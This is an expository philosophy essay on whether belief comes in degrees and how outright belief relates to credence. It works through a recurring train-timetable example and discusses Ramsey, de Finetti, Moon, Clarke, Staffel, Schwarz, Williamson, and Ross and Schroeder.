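# Whether belief and valuing come in degrees, and when a yes-or-no report of them is true

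## What varies in degree when someone believes something

A belief report is a sentence used to say whether someone believes something, such as "she believes the shop is open" or "he doesn't believe the rumour". To believe a claim, in the usual philosophical sense, is to regard it as true. Jackson's *The relationship between belief and credence* sets out a standard scheme in which a person can believe a claim, disbelieve it, or withhold belief (stay undecided). The scheme doesn't include believing a claim a little. Yet people are surer of some beliefs than of others, give some up more easily, and sometimes act on a belief only half the time. Philosophers disagree about how the yes-or-no state relates to these matters of degree.

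Suppose Nadia is having dinner at a friend's house and will go home by train. She looked at the timetable a few months ago and remembers that the last train leaves at 23:10. Does she believe that it leaves at 23:10? Her host might say yes straight away, since that is what she told him. But someone could press the question in several ways, and the answers need not agree:

- How sure is she? This is her *confidence*. Nadia would say she is about nine-tenths sure.
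- How hard would it be to change her mind? This is the *firmness* of her view. If another guest remarks that he thought it was 22:50, Nadia begins to doubt at once.
- How far do her speech, actions, feelings and inferences fit the belief? This is her *degree of match*. Nadia says "23:10" whenever anyone asks. But for years the last train left at 22:50, and she has told the babysitter to expect her at the hour when the old train would have brought her home.

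Two people can be equally confident of something but differ in how firmly they hold that confidence. Nadia's neighbour Tomas takes the late train every week, and he too is nine-tenths sure that it will leave at 23:10 tonight, because he knows that the railway changes the schedule on about one night in ten. The other guest's remark would not change his confidence. In their exchange of essays, *Are Credences Different from Beliefs?*, the philosophers Clarke and Staffel (2022) agree that people can treat something as true more or less firmly, and Staffel adds that people can also hold any level of confidence, high or low, more or less firmly. Someone who has watched a coin land heads on half of a thousand tosses is only half sure that the next toss will be heads, but it would take a lot to change her level of confidence.

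Degree of match can also differ from confidence. Some of Nadia's behaviour could be caution, since a person who is nine-tenths sure has some reason to set off early. But caution does not explain what she told the babysitter. She was relying on the old timetable then, and she would have been just as sure of 23:10 if the host had asked her a minute later.

### Credence and two rules of probability

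Philosophers often represent confidence by a number from 0 to 1, called a *credence*. A credence of 1 is the greatest possible confidence that a claim is true, and 0 is the greatest possible confidence that it is false. Jackson believes both that 1 + 1 = 2 and that tomorrow will be sunny, but she puts her credence at about 0.9999 in the first and about 0.9 in the second. Credences can also differ between claims on which a person withholds belief. In an example from Moon and Jackson, in *Credence*, someone withholds belief that there is an even number of ducks and that a six-sided die will land on 2 or 3. This person is more confident that the number of ducks is even, which is reasonable because the die has only a one-in-three chance of landing on 2 or 3.

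Nadia can have a confidence of 0.9 without having that number in her head. Staffel, replying to Clarke, borrows a comparison from the philosopher Michael Titelbaum: physicists give a gas a temperature in degrees although no molecule contains a number. A single number is often too exact. Kaplan (1996), in *The Bayesian Challenge*, imagines an investigator who has finished her work on a crime and is fairly confident that the lawyer did it. Any figure below 0.8 would understate her confidence and any figure above 0.9 would overstate it, but nothing about her determines an exact figure in between, so a range describes her confidence better.

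Moon and Jackson treat "credence" and "confidence" as synonyms. Clarke thinks this is a mistake because he takes confidence to be a feeling distinct from credence. Goodman, in *Degrees of confidence are not subjective probabilities*, challenges the standard assumption that how confident someone is of a claim equals how likely she thinks it is. It is safest to use "confidence" for how sure a person is and "credence" for the number that represents it.

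Two rules of probability say how a person's credences should fit together. For a claim *p* and its negation:

credence in *p* + credence in not-*p* = 1

If Nadia's credence that the train leaves at 23:10 is 0.9, her credence that it does not should be 0.1. The other rule covers two claims together, and it holds only when they are *independent*, meaning that learning whether one is true would leave her credence in the other unchanged:

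credence in (*p* and *q*) = credence in *p* × credence in *q*

Say she is also 0.9 confident that the babysitter can stay until midnight. The train has nothing to do with the babysitter, so her credence that both claims are true should be 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. With ten independent claims at 0.9 each, her credence that all ten are true should be only about 0.35. Multiplying can give a badly wrong answer when the claims aren't independent. Suppose Nadia remembers two departure times from one timetable, and her only worry is that the whole timetable is out of date. Then the two times are either both right or both wrong, and her credence that both are right should stay at 0.9.

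Coherent credences obey the probability rules, but actual people break those rules. Moon and Jackson say they do not assume that anyone's credences obey them, though rationality might require it.

### Measuring credence by bets and choices

Calling someone "nine-tenths sure" is meaningful only if there is some way to tell nine-tenths from eight-tenths. The British philosopher Frank Ramsey pointed out in 1926 that if a phrase like "a belief two-thirds of certainty" meant nothing, neither would a mathematics of such beliefs. He and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, working in the 1920s and 1930s, measured degrees of belief by what people would choose.

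De Finetti's method, as Clarke and Staffel describe it, uses betting prices. Offer Nadia a ticket that pays £1 if tonight's last train leaves at 23:10 and nothing if it does not. If her credence is 0.9, the ticket is worth this much to her on average:

(0.9 × £1) + (0.1 × £0) = £0.90

She should consider the ticket a bargain at 80p and turn it down at 95p. She would be equally willing to buy or sell it at 90p. Her credence is that price as a fraction of the £1 prize, or 0.9.

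Betting prices also give a reason for the rule about negations. Suppose Nadia would pay 90p for this ticket and 30p for a second ticket that pays £1 if the train does *not* leave at 23:10. If she buys both, she spends £1.20 and exactly one ticket pays, so she loses 20p whether or not the train leaves then. If her two prices added up to less than £1, someone could buy both tickets from her at those prices, and she would again lose money either way. She avoids a certain loss only if her prices add up to exactly £1.

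Money is an imperfect measure, however, because an extra pound means less to a person the more pounds she has. Nadia might happily pay 90p for a chance at £1 but refuse to pay £90,000 for the same chance at £100,000, even though her credence about the train is the same in both cases. Ramsey avoided this problem by starting from preferences of every kind and working out from them both how much a person values various outcomes and how confident she is. He began with an even chance, which he could identify without using numbers. Suppose Nadia prefers one prize to another, but doesn't mind which she gets if a claim is true and which she gets if it is false. Then she is exactly half sure of the claim, provided she doesn't care whether the claim itself is true. Even-chance gambles then give a scale of value, because an outcome lies halfway between two others if she is indifferent between having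 it for certain and taking an even chance of either.

With that scale in hand, credence comes out of ordinary choices. Suppose staying to the end of dinner and catching the train is worth 10 to Nadia, and staying only to find the train gone is worth 0. Another guest offers her a lift now, which would be worth 9, since she would miss dessert. If she cannot choose between the lift and staying, then her credence *c* that the train leaves at 23:10 must satisfy

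9 = (*c* × 10) + ((1 − *c*) × 0)

so *c* is 0.9. Had she been torn when the lift was worth only 7 to her, her credence would have been 0.7. Ramsey proved that if someone's preferences meet certain conditions, they contain enough information to fix her credences in this way. One of the conditions is that she does not prefer dinner to a film, a film to a walk, and a walk to dinner. People's preferences are not always so tidy, and where they are not, the method has no definite answer to give.

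Ramsey considered a simpler proposal, that a person's degree of belief is the intensity of the feeling of conviction that comes with it. He rejected it partly because the intensity of feelings is hard to put numbers on. More seriously, he thought the proposal plainly false, because the beliefs people hold most strongly often come with hardly any feeling: "no one feels strongly about things he takes for granted." Nadia has no feeling of conviction that the station is still standing, but she would bet almost anything on it. Clarke and Staffel note that de Finetti once described probability as a psychological sensation, but he too held that only a procedure for measuring it gives the idea a precise meaning.

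### Dispositions

A readiness to buy a ticket at 90p is an example of a *disposition*, a tendency to act, feel or think in a certain way under certain conditions. Schwitzgebel (2000), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, states this as a conditional: if condition C holds, the object will enter, or is likely to enter, state S. Salt is soluble because it tends to dissolve in water. In Schwitzgebel's example, Carlos is disposed today to get angry when his car doesn't start, because if it doesn't start today he will probably get angry. A disposition can be present even when its condition doesn't hold, so salt in a dry jar is still soluble, and Carlos still has his disposition on a morning when his car starts.

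Betting behaviour is only a small part of the dispositions that go with a belief. Schwitzgebel lists some others for the belief that there is beer in the fridge. A person with this belief tends to say so, to look there when she wants a beer, and to offer one to a thirsty guest. She would be surprised to open the fridge and find none, and she is ready to draw conclusions, such as that there is beer in the house. On Schwitzgebel's account, the more of these dispositions a person has, and the more central they are to what people associate with the belief, the better she fits it, but no single disposition is required or enough. He adds that having a disposition may itself be a matter of degree.

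Not every failure to act on a belief counts against having it. Schwitzgebel's Joe is stingy and tells his guests that he has no beer, but nobody would conclude that he has forgotten the beer in his fridge. His stinginess explains the denial and leaves his other behavior unchanged, so he will still head for the fridge when the guests go home. Similarly, if Nadia leaves dinner early, her leaving is evidence about what she believes about trains if she keeps slipping back into the old timetable, but not if she is just bored.

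### Thresholds

A *threshold* is a point on a scale at which a yes-or-no description becomes true. Moon and Jackson report Kaplan's example of being a millionaire. Wealth comes in amounts, and a millionaire is simply someone who has enough of it. A woman with £999,999 becomes a millionaire when she gets one more pound, although that pound makes almost no difference to how she lives. Someone with £40 million is also a millionaire, and the word does not distinguish between the two.

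On what philosophers call the threshold view, to believe a claim is to have a high enough credence in it. Nadia believes that the last train leaves at 23:10 if the threshold is 0.85 but not if it is 0.95, even though nothing about her is different. One could equally set a threshold for degree of match and say that a person believes a claim when she fits the belief well enough. Nadia might then meet one threshold but not the other, depending on where the two are set. Being a millionaire also requires meeting a threshold, but the meaning of the word includes the figure. The meaning of "believes" includes no figure, so anyone who treats belief this way has to find a threshold or argue for one.

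Belief may not be a region on any such scale at all. Kaplan's investigator tells her superior that her confidence is between 0.8 and 0.9, and a colleague who has heard this asks whether she *believes* the lawyer did it. If belief is high enough credence, he already has every fact he needs about her and is asking only whether that level is high enough. If belief is a further state of mind, she might have it or lack it at that same level of confidence, so she has not yet answered him.

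### Valuing, and why reporters need an answer

Valuing raises the same difficulties. Suppose a friend says that Nadia values time with her father. The *importance* of that time, meaning the weight she gives it against other things, comes in degrees. She might cancel a weekend away to see him, but not a job interview. How firmly she holds the value can also vary, since she could keep it through years of quarrels or drop it after one. Her conduct and feelings might fit the value only in part, as when she misses him often but seldom rings. Ramsey's method would measure how strongly she prefers a visit to a weekend away, but it wouldn't settle whether preferring something strongly is the same as valuing it, or how strong a preference would be enough.

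Anyone who reports what another person believes or values has to take a position on these questions, if only by choosing a verb. People draw practical conclusions from a plain "yes". If the babysitter hears that Nadia believes the last train leaves at 23:10, she will expect Nadia home after that train, which is not what Nadia told her. Two people can also give opposite reports about Nadia for different reasons. They may agree that her credence is 0.9 but disagree about how much credence belief requires, and no further fact about her confidence will settle that. Or each may be right about a different thing, because one asked her how sure she is and the other watched her put on her coat at half past ten.

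## Deciding whether belief itself comes in degrees

Nadia can be more or less sure that the last train leaves at 23:10, and she can be more or less easily persuaded otherwise. Many philosophers treat talk of "degrees of belief" as uncontroversial, but Andrew Moon argues in *Beliefs Do Not Come in Degrees* (2017) that belief is like citizenship or pregnancy, which a person has or lacks, rather than like height or mass. If Moon is wrong, "she believes it" leaves out an amount, much as "she has savings" does, and a listener can fairly ask how much she believes it. If he is right, that question has no answer, and anyone who asks it must want to know something else about her, such as how sure she is.

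Moon's claim is narrower than his title suggests, because it concerns only the state that people ordinarily report with the word "believes". He agrees that confidence comes in degrees, and he doesn't object to theorists who define "degree of belief" as a technical term, as Richard Jeffrey did when he adopted Ramsey's work. But such a definition doesn't settle whether ordinary belief comes in degrees, just as someone who used "God" to mean the politician Ralph Nader, and then argued that Nader doesn't exist, would have told philosophers of religion nothing about God.

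### The arguments from confidence and from firmness

Franz Huber opens a collection of papers called *Degrees of Belief* by remarking that we are fairly confident our computers will start when we press the power button, but much more confident that the sun will rise tomorrow. Moon finds similar passages in several other philosophers, who all offer examples of more and less confidence as examples of more and less belief. Their reasoning seems to be:

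1. Confidence comes in degrees.
2. Having confidence that something is so is the same as believing it.
3. So belief comes in degrees.

Moon complains that nobody gives a reason for treating confidence and belief as the same. Having two words for them is only weak evidence that they differ, since English has many synonyms. Cases of low confidence are stronger evidence. Nadia has a little confidence, about one-tenth, that the last train leaves at some time other than 23:10, but she does not believe that it does. So having some confidence in a claim cannot be the same as believing it. Someone who equates the two could reply that belief is *high* confidence (the threshold view), but Moon argues separately that even then belief would not come in degrees.

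Other philosophers start from how firmly or strongly people believe things. Daniel Hunter believes much more firmly that 2 + 2 = 4 than that Neanderthals buried their dead. Richard Pettigrew says he believes more strongly that the sun will rise tomorrow than that it will rise every day for a week, and that he believes either of these much more strongly than that there will be an earthquake in Bristol tomorrow. The Bristol example is strange because Pettigrew presumably doesn't believe at all that there will be an earthquake. He seems to be ranking claims by how likely he finds them, including some he rejects.

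Moon accepts that people believe some things more firmly than others, but he argues that a thing can have a property that comes in degrees without coming in degrees itself. A deer has mass, which comes in degrees, but deer do not. Similarly, you see a panda whether you see it clearly or dimly. He says that reports of how firmly or doubtfully someone believes a claim describe a plain belief together with an amount of something else. One person believes a claim more firmly than another if both believe it and the first would give it up less easily. Someone who believes a claim "with some doubt" believes it and is less than completely confident.

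Moon uses a story to show that firmness is different from confidence. Fred reads a religious text that he takes to be infallible and comes to believe that it will rain on 1 January 3000. He is only moderately confident, because he knows that he may have misread the text. Later he has a vision of an angel, who tells him that any further evidence about the rain, for or against, will be misleading. Fred trusts the vision absolutely, so his confidence doesn't change when people bring him evidence. By old age he has forgotten the vision and goes on believing out of habit, with the same moderate confidence, and even another angel would probably not change his mind. His belief is about as firm as a belief can be, but he is still only moderately confident that it will rain.

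Fred's story is far-fetched, but Tomas, whom the dinner guest's remark would not move from nine-tenths, shows much the same thing in ordinary life. Moon adds that people can be firm without believing either way, since some agnostics would find it extremely hard to become theists or atheists. Firmness is therefore a poor candidate for an amount of belief, because these agnostics are very firm even though they hold neither belief.

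These replies show that the arguments from confidence and firmness fail, but not that belief is ungraded, since a bad argument can have a true conclusion. Moon also appeals directly to intuition. Suppose Jay believes that unicorns are real. Moon thinks Jay can't believe this to a greater or lesser degree, just as someone can't see a panda to a greater or lesser degree. Readers who don't share this intuition will need some further reason to accept that belief is ungraded.

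### "Much confidence" and "much belief"

Grammar might help decide whether belief comes in degrees. An expression is *gradable* if it combines naturally with words such as "more", "very" or "fully". In 2008 Scott Sturgeon argued that "believes" is gradable because "John believes that P more than Jane does" and "John believes that P but not fully" are ordinary English. In another paper, he observes that one believer can sensibly ask another how strong her faith is. He thinks common sense includes two pictures of belief. In one, people believe, disbelieve or suspend judgment, and in the other, they believe to some degree.

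A few years earlier, Hacker had used nearly the same sentences in *Of the Ontology of Belief* to argue the opposite. He was attacking David Hume's view that believing something is having a certain feeling about it. Feelings come in degrees: you can be a little depressed or very cheerful. But Hacker says that he cannot believe something more than you do, or believe it just a little, although he can be more certain of it than you are, and he concludes that belief is not a feeling. He allows that people believe things "strongly" and "firmly", but points out that they don't believe them "weakly" or "moderately", and he takes "firmly" to describe how hard the belief is to shake. New evidence may increase his conviction, but he would not say that his belief had grown.

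Moon hears English as Hacker does, and he looks for a test that depends less on one or two disputed sentences. "I have much confidence that she is the one" makes sense. "I have much belief that she is the one" does not. Grammarians distinguish mass nouns, which go with "much" and "little" (lava, stamina), from count nouns, which go with "many" and with numbers (trees, toys). Some words work both ways, so that a person can have *a* hope and can also have *little* hope. Moon's argument runs as follows:

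1. If an attitude to a claim comes in degrees, we can use a mass noun to say how much of it one person has, as in "much fear", "little doubt" and "little hope".
2. We cannot do this with "belief".
3. So belief does not come in degrees.

"There is more religious belief in this century than in the last" compares how many beliefs there are in two populations, not how much belief any one person has, so it is only an apparent exception.

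The claim about mass nouns is a generalisation from examples, and Moon himself gives a reason to be careful with such tests. People don't say that Fred has more height than Sally, yet height comes in degrees. They say that Fred is taller. English could likewise have a way to talk about amounts of belief without the noun "belief", and Sturgeon thinks that "believes it more" is one.

Moon answers that when "John believes it more than Jane does" sounds acceptable, people are hearing it as "John believes it more firmly" or "with more confidence". He takes "but not fully" to mean that John isn't certain. People also say "That's very true", "She is very pregnant" and "He is more alive now than ever", and we don't conclude that truth, pregnancy and life come in degrees. The last two sentences describe how far the baby has developed and how much energy the man has.

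Williamson (2020), in *Knowledge, Credence, and the Strength of Belief*, gives Sturgeon some support. He finds nothing wrong with saying that a man sort of believes Spurs will win but doesn't fully believe it, and he thinks "fully" works there as it does in "fully accept" or "fully comply". He concludes that people associate "believe" with a rough scale. The bottom of that scale is above credence 0, because a woman who gives herself a one-in-a-million chance of having passed an exam does not believe "to some degree" that she passed. But Williamson also suggests that "He fully believes that he passed" may mean only that he is sure he passed, which is the sort of paraphrase Moon wants.

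Moon thinks the evidence favours his side overall, but he admits that arguments from language are unlikely to move people whose linguistic intuitions differ from his. The evidence seems more evenly balanced than he suggests, since competent speakers disagree about the sentences and each side can explain away the other's intuitions.

### The argument from determinables

Moon's most ambitious argument doesn't rely on facts about English. He begins by noting that a property can come in degrees even if everything either has it or lacks it. The Earth either has mass or it doesn't, yet mass is a standard example of something that comes in degrees. Moon therefore rejects an argument that might appeal to others who think belief is ungraded, namely that one either believes a thing or doesn't. For Moon, a property comes in degrees if two things could both have it, with one having more of it than the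 other.

Moon uses a distinction from metaphysics to explain how two things can both have a property fully when one has more of it. A *determinable* is a general property, such as being red or having mass, and its *determinates* are the specific ways of having it. His snow globe and his marble both have mass, the globe by being 25 grams and the marble by being 5 grams. Anything that has a determinate must also have the determinable, so nothing can be 5 grams without having mass. Some determinates run from less to more, as masses do, but colours don't, since a red thing does not have more colour than an orange one.

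The argument then goes like this:

1. If belief comes in degrees, there are specific ways of believing a claim that run from less to more.
2. They cannot be all the levels of confidence, from small to complete. Whoever has a determinate has the determinable, and someone with a small amount of confidence in a claim may not believe it.
3. They might be only the high levels of confidence, if the threshold view is right. Anyone at one of those levels would believe the claim.
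4. But if one property comes in degrees, and the determinates of another property are some but not all of its determinates, then that other property does not come in degrees. Moon calls this the *Anti-Threshold Condition*.
5. So high levels of confidence will not do either, and no other candidate is plausible.
6. So belief does not come in degrees.

Being a millionaire is the model for the Anti-Threshold Condition. Someone with $1,000,010 has more money than someone with $1,000,005 but is not more of a millionaire.

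Moon accepts some surprising results of this condition. Suppose that among eleven-year-old boys "tall" means at least 60 inches. Then being tall does not come in degrees, although height does. Moon points out that Billy can be taller than Sandy when neither is tall, so "taller" must compare their heights and not some amount of tallness. Being very tall might mean having a height of at least 65 inches, and that does not come in degrees either. Moon says the same about fear. Having fear comes in degrees, but being afraid does not, because on his account it is having enough fear.

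If the Anti-Threshold Condition is true, the threshold view of belief has the odd consequence that belief does not come in degrees, even though it consists only of confidence, which does.

Moon says that he cannot examine every possible set of determinates and has picked the two most plausible. Degrees of firmness are also worth considering. Anyone who believes a claim very firmly believes it, so degrees of firm believing pass the test that low confidence failed. Moon would have to reply that believing more firmly is not believing *more*, which is what he said about the deer and the panda, so on this point the argument from determinables adds nothing to the earlier one.

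### Clarke's reply

Clarke and Staffel both discuss Moon's paper in their exchange, and Clarke answers it at length. He separates Moon's arguments that the ordinary notion of belief has no degrees from those that no graded notion could be a notion of belief at all. He accepts the first conclusion and rejects the second. He argues mainly against the Anti-Threshold Condition, because it would prevent anyone who treats belief as one part of a scale of credence from calling the points on that scale degrees of belief.

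Clarke begins with the claim that Billy can be taller than Sandy when neither is tall. Gradable adjectives don't all behave like "tall". The linguist Christopher Kennedy sorts them into three classes according to what follows from a comparison:

| Class | Comparison | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum absolute | The floor is wetter than the countertop | The floor is wet |
| Maximum absolute | The floor is drier than the countertop | The countertop is not dry |
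| Relative | Rod A is longer than rod B | Nothing about whether either rod is long |

"Tall" is relative, like "long". Moon says that the comparison between Billy and Sandy holds whether or not either is tall, but he could not say the same of "wet". His remark therefore gives little support to a condition that is supposed to cover every property. For people who accept Sturgeon's sentence "John believes it more than Jane does", it seems to follow that John believes it. If so, "believes" resembles "wet" more than "tall" on Kennedy's test.

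Clarke also offers apparent counterexamples to the Anti-Threshold Condition. Some degrees of thirst amount to being parched and others do not, so the condition implies that being parched does not come in degrees. Yet one person can be more parched than another. The same is true of "towering", "massive" and "agape". Clarke grants that Moon could insist "more parched" means "parched, and more thirsty", but he sees no reason why anyone must read it that way.

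Profit, which Clarke doesn't discuss, may be harder to explain away. A company makes a profit when its result for the year is above zero, so the Anti-Threshold Condition implies that profit doesn't come in degrees. But one company can make more profit than another, and we can describe profit with "much" and "little". Profit differs from being a millionaire because people measure profit up from its threshold, but have no use for an amount of millionairehood measured up from the first million. So even if believing is having confidence above some threshold, belief could still come in degrees, depending on whether people have any use for an amount of belief measured up from that threshold.

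Clarke's own account of degrees of belief starts with the example of marriage. Some marriages are stronger than others, but in every jurisdiction Clarke knows of, a couple is either married or not. He imagines a country called Freedonia, where reformers notice that marriage combines many separable things, such as living together, sharing income and inheriting from each other. Some of these come in degrees, since a couple may sleep in the same home every night or only at weekends. The reformers therefore create a graded relation called "matrimony". Partners share income in proportion to their degree of matrimony, and above a certain degree a court cannot make them testify against each other. Traditional marriage still exists as the highest degree.

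Clarke thinks that credence is a deliberate generalisation of belief, as the idea of an ellipse generalises the idea of a circle, and so deserves the name "degree of belief". The ordinary notion of belief links it to what people assert, how they act and what they reason from. Someone who believes that the cat is on the mat says so, and acts as if it is. Ramsey and de Finetti loosened the link with action to include people who act as if a claim is true in some circumstances but not in others. Ramsey described the degree of a belief as, roughly, how far we are prepared to act on it. Loosening the link with assertion would include people who say only that the cat is "probably" on the mat.

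The history is a good reason to let theorists keep the phrase, but it doesn't make the ordinary state come in degrees. Clarke's own story is compatible with Moon's view here, since the Freedonian reformers chose a new word and a couple could still be simply married or not. Moon can therefore keep his modest conclusion that nothing in the facts about confidence, firmness or ordinary speech shows that what people report with a plain "believes" comes in degrees. The stronger conclusion, that nothing could properly count as a degree of belief, fails because it needs the Anti-Threshold Condition. Moon's tolerance of technical definitions suggests that he has little need of this stronger conclusion.

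Staffel finds the dispute less interesting than Clarke does. People sometimes treat a claim as true, and sometimes they treat it as more or less likely. If I hold six of the ten tickets in a lottery and you hold four, I think I am likelier to win, but I don't treat it as true that I will. Staffel says that once we distinguish these two attitudes, it is fairly obvious that only the second comes in degrees. She doesn't much mind which one is called "belief". Her view leaves open whether one is a special case of the other, as Clarke thinks.

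### Earthquakes

Schwarz, in *Beliefs, degrees of belief, and earthquakes*, doubts that there is an ungraded state to argue about. Seismologists say "an earthquake of magnitude 6.4" and everyone says "an earthquake", but nobody concludes that there are graded and ungraded earthquakes and then studies how the two are related. Every earthquake has some strength, which the plain word doesn't specify. It is for linguists, not geologists, to ask how strong a tremor must be before people will call it an earthquake, or whether the damage it does makes a difference.

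Schwarz thinks beliefs are much the same. When he wrote, he believed that he worked for the University of Edinburgh and that David Cameron would resign in October, and he believed the first more strongly. If someone asked how strong one of these beliefs was, it would be bizarre to answer that it was all-or-nothing and so had no strength. He allows that strength may be measured in several ways, by a person's choices or by her evidence, and that these measures may not agree exactly, just as seismologists could have counted an earthquake's duration as part of its strength.

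Moon could accept much of this. "Much earthquake" is as bad as "much belief", and an earthquake has a magnitude in the way a deer has a mass. Moon and Schwarz disagree about whether the question "Does she believe it?" is about anything beyond the strength of her view. For Schwarz, knowing exactly how strongly Nadia leans towards 23:10 and still wondering whether she *really* believes it may be like reading the seismograph and still wondering whether it was really an earthquake.

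Schwarz does find one use for an ungraded notion of belief. Roughly, someone believes a claim in this sense if she is disposed to sincerely agree with a sentence that expresses it in a language she speaks well. By that standard, Nadia believes that the train leaves at 23:10, because she says so whenever anyone asks. Schwarz does not claim that this covers everything people mean by "belief", and it leaves out what she told the babysitter.

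### Strength that is not credence

Williamson argues that credence is the wrong measure of how strong a belief is, though it seems the natural one. In his example, Lottie has one of the 10,000 tickets in a fair lottery with a single winner. She knows that her ticket's chance of losing is 0.9999 and bets accordingly, but she is cautious and forms no belief about whether it will lose. Then it wins. Williamson says that Lottie was not mistaken about anything, as she would have been if she had believed that her ticket would lose. So she didn't believe it, despite a credence of 0.9999.

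Raising the credence to 1 doesn't help. Indira knows that someone will toss a fair coin infinitely many times. The chance that the first ten tosses all land heads is 1 in 1,024. It halves with each further toss, and the chance that *every* toss lands heads is 0. So Indira gives credence 1 to the claim that tails will come up at least once. But she doesn't rule out the run of heads, with good reason, since every other particular sequence also has a chance of 0. If she ruled out everything with a chance of 0, she would rule out every possible sequence, although she knows that one of them will happen.

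A defender of the threshold view could say that Lottie did believe her ticket would lose, and was blamelessly wrong, but Williamson's description of what belief does makes that harder to accept. He suggests that believing something outright involves being disposed to rely on it as a premise when deciding what to do. If Lottie relied on the claim that her ticket will lose, she might as well throw the ticket away. She relies instead on the claim that its chance of losing is 0.9999, which is a reason to sell it cheaply but not to throw it away. Similarly, a juror may grow more confident of a man's guilt as the evidence comes in, but deliberately hold off believing it until she has heard the closing arguments.

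On this account, outright belief has a kind of strength, because a person can be more or less willing to rely on a claim. Williamson suggests that this willingness often decreases as the stakes rise. Nadia relies on 23:10 when she decides whether to have coffee, but she would look up the timetable if she had to be at a hospital before an operation. Her caution alone does not distinguish reliance from credence, since someone with a credence of 0.9 also has more reason to check when more is at stake. Lottie's case does distinguish them, because she may not be willing to rely on the claim at all, even though her credence is almost as high as it can be.

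In *On Believing and Being Convinced*, Silva develops a similar idea about being convinced, a state that people readily describe in degrees. He takes a person's degree of conviction to be roughly the strength of her disposition to rely on a claim. On this view, thinking something, being convinced of it and being certain of it are progressively higher thresholds on the same scale. He argues that degrees of conviction are neither credences nor degrees of how hard a person's mind is to change, so neither Lottie's credence of 0.9999 nor Fred's stubbornness would measure how convinced they are.

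### What a reporter may conclude

We can say that Nadia believes something, or that she doesn't, without first settling whether belief comes in degrees. Moon and Schwarz both allow such reports, though they disagree about what underlies them. We can also give Nadia's "degree of belief" as 0.9, as long as readers can tell that the phrase means credence.

Comparisons need more care. If the host asks whether Nadia believes in the 23:10 train less than Tomas does, a bare "yes" could mislead him, because they are equally confident. Nadia would give up her view more easily, and Tomas may be more willing to rely on his when something important depends on it. Either difference would be worth telling the host, and neither follows from the other or from their shared confidence of 0.9.

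## Deciding which mental state a yes-or-no report describes

When Nadia's host tells another guest that she believes the last train leaves at 23:10, something about her mind has to make his report true. Philosophers give four main answers about what that is:

- *Belief is a kind of credence.* His report means that Nadia's credence in 23:10 is high enough. Philosophers call this the credence-first view.
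- *Credence is a kind of belief.* His report means that she has a belief about the train. Her being nine-tenths sure is a different belief, that 23:10 is nine-tenths likely. This is the belief-first view.
- *Belief and credence are separate states.* His report means that she takes it to be true that the train leaves at 23:10, and her credence is another matter. Philosophers call this view dualism.
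- *There is no outright belief.* His report picks out nothing in her mind, and he would do better to give her credence. This is eliminativism about belief.

Credence-first philosophers say that belief "reduces" to credence, and belief-first philosophers say the reverse. On every meaning of "reduces" that Jackson distinguishes, if belief reduces to credence, two people with all the same credences must have the same beliefs. Some credence-first philosophers say that belief also depends on what is at stake. So the credence-first view would be false if two people could have all the same credences and the same things at stake but different beliefs.

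### Treating a claim as true

The credence-first view treats belief as just the top part of the credence scale. The view is simple because it adds no state beyond the credences we already need to explain how people bet and plan under uncertainty. Ross and Schroeder (2011) argue in *Belief, Credence, and Pragmatic Encroachment* that it leaves out what belief does in reasoning.

In Ross and Schroeder's main example, Renzo has twenty minutes to return a DVD. The express train costs $3 and will get him there on time. The Broadway train costs $2 but is as likely as not to skip his stop, in which case he will also pay a $5 fine. The Broadway train would therefore cost him $4.50 on average, so he takes the express. Renzo isn't certain that the fares are the same as last week, or that nobody will mug him on the way, but he ignores these possibilities when he compares the costs. He *treats it as true*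 that the express will cost him $3, which Ross and Schroeder define as weighing his options as he would on the supposition that it will.

Now suppose that Renzo allows for a 1-in-10,000 chance that the scanner will reject his ticket and he will have to buy another. His average costs are then:

Broadway: (0.49995 × $2) + (0.49995 × $7) + (0.00005 × $4) + (0.00005 × $9) = $4.5002

Express: (0.9999 × $3) + (0.0001 × $6) = $3.0003

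He takes the express again, just as he would if he were sure that the scanner would accept his ticket, but this time he has treated that as very probable rather than as true.

This is Staffel's distinction between treating a claim as true and treating it as more or less likely. Only the first rules out the possibility that it is false. Weatherson (2024), in *Knowledge*, quotes her on this point and gives up his earlier account, which inferred a person's beliefs from the outputs of their deliberation. He now thinks he should have looked at the inputs. Renzo's two calculations have the same output, so nobody could tell from the train he catches which one he did.

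Ross and Schroeder think that people can't avoid treating some uncertain claims as true. If Renzo allowed for everything that might happen, the shop would close before he had chosen a train. He also can't work out each time what to ignore, because that reasoning would itself require him to ignore some things. So people must be disposed to treat some claims as true automatically, and it must be possible to override the disposition. In another of their examples, Sarah has heard that the sandwich on the right is almond butter, and she gives it to a friend who asks for one. When her visitor is a nephew with a severe peanut allergy, she gives him the tuna sandwich instead, because the other one might be peanut butter. Ross and Schroeder suggest that believing something consists in, or at least involves, this kind of default disposition to treat it as true.

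They then argue that no level of credence guarantees such a disposition. In their example, Quirin is disposed to treat a claim as true when his credence in it is between 0.99 and 0.999999. When his credence is higher than that but less than 1, he is disposed to treat the claim as extremely probable instead. If believing something is having a high enough credence in it, then anything Quirin believes at 0.995 he also believes at 0.9999999, even though he is no longer disposed to treat it as true. A credence of exactly 1 would rule out error, but Ross and Schroeder think it would be too strong, because Sarah could never override it and would hand her nephew the sandwich.

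A credence-first philosopher can accept what happens to Quirin but deny that it matters, since nobody is known to have a mind like his. In actual people, a high credence may *cause* the disposition to treat a claim as true. A belief report could then describe the credence, and the disposition would follow as its effect. She could also say that it is rational to treat a claim as true when one's credence in it is high enough. Ross and Schroeder answer that what people do automatically can differ from what it would be rational for them to do. That is right, but it doesn't show that the two actually differ.

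### Being mistaken

Suppose you have a credence of 0.99 in something and it turns out to be false. If someone crows that you were wrong, you could answer that you took no stand on whether it was true. You thought it very probable, and you gave some probability to its being false. Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath used this exchange against the view that belief is credence above a fixed threshold. Ross and Schroeder turn it on Fantl and McGrath's own view, on which the threshold depends on what is at stake. Their argument goes like this:

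1. Anyone who believes something false is wrong about it.
2. Having a credence below 1 in a claim commits a person to acknowledging that it might be false.
3. An attitude that commits her to acknowledging this cannot be what makes her wrong.
4. So having a credence below 1 in a claim cannot be believing it.

The third step is doubtful. Nadia might tell her host, "It leaves at 23:10, though I could be mistaken." If the train left at 22:50, she was mistaken, even though she admitted the possibility. A two-state theorist can say that her belief made her wrong and that the admission came from her credence. But a credence-first philosopher can explain this without positing two states. He can say that being wrong about something is just having a high enough credence in it when it is false, and that "I took no stand" is a good defence only for people whose credence was below the threshold. This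 reply is convincing for Nadia, who told people the time without hedging. It is less convincing for someone like Williamson's Lottie, who says only that her lottery ticket will very probably lose.

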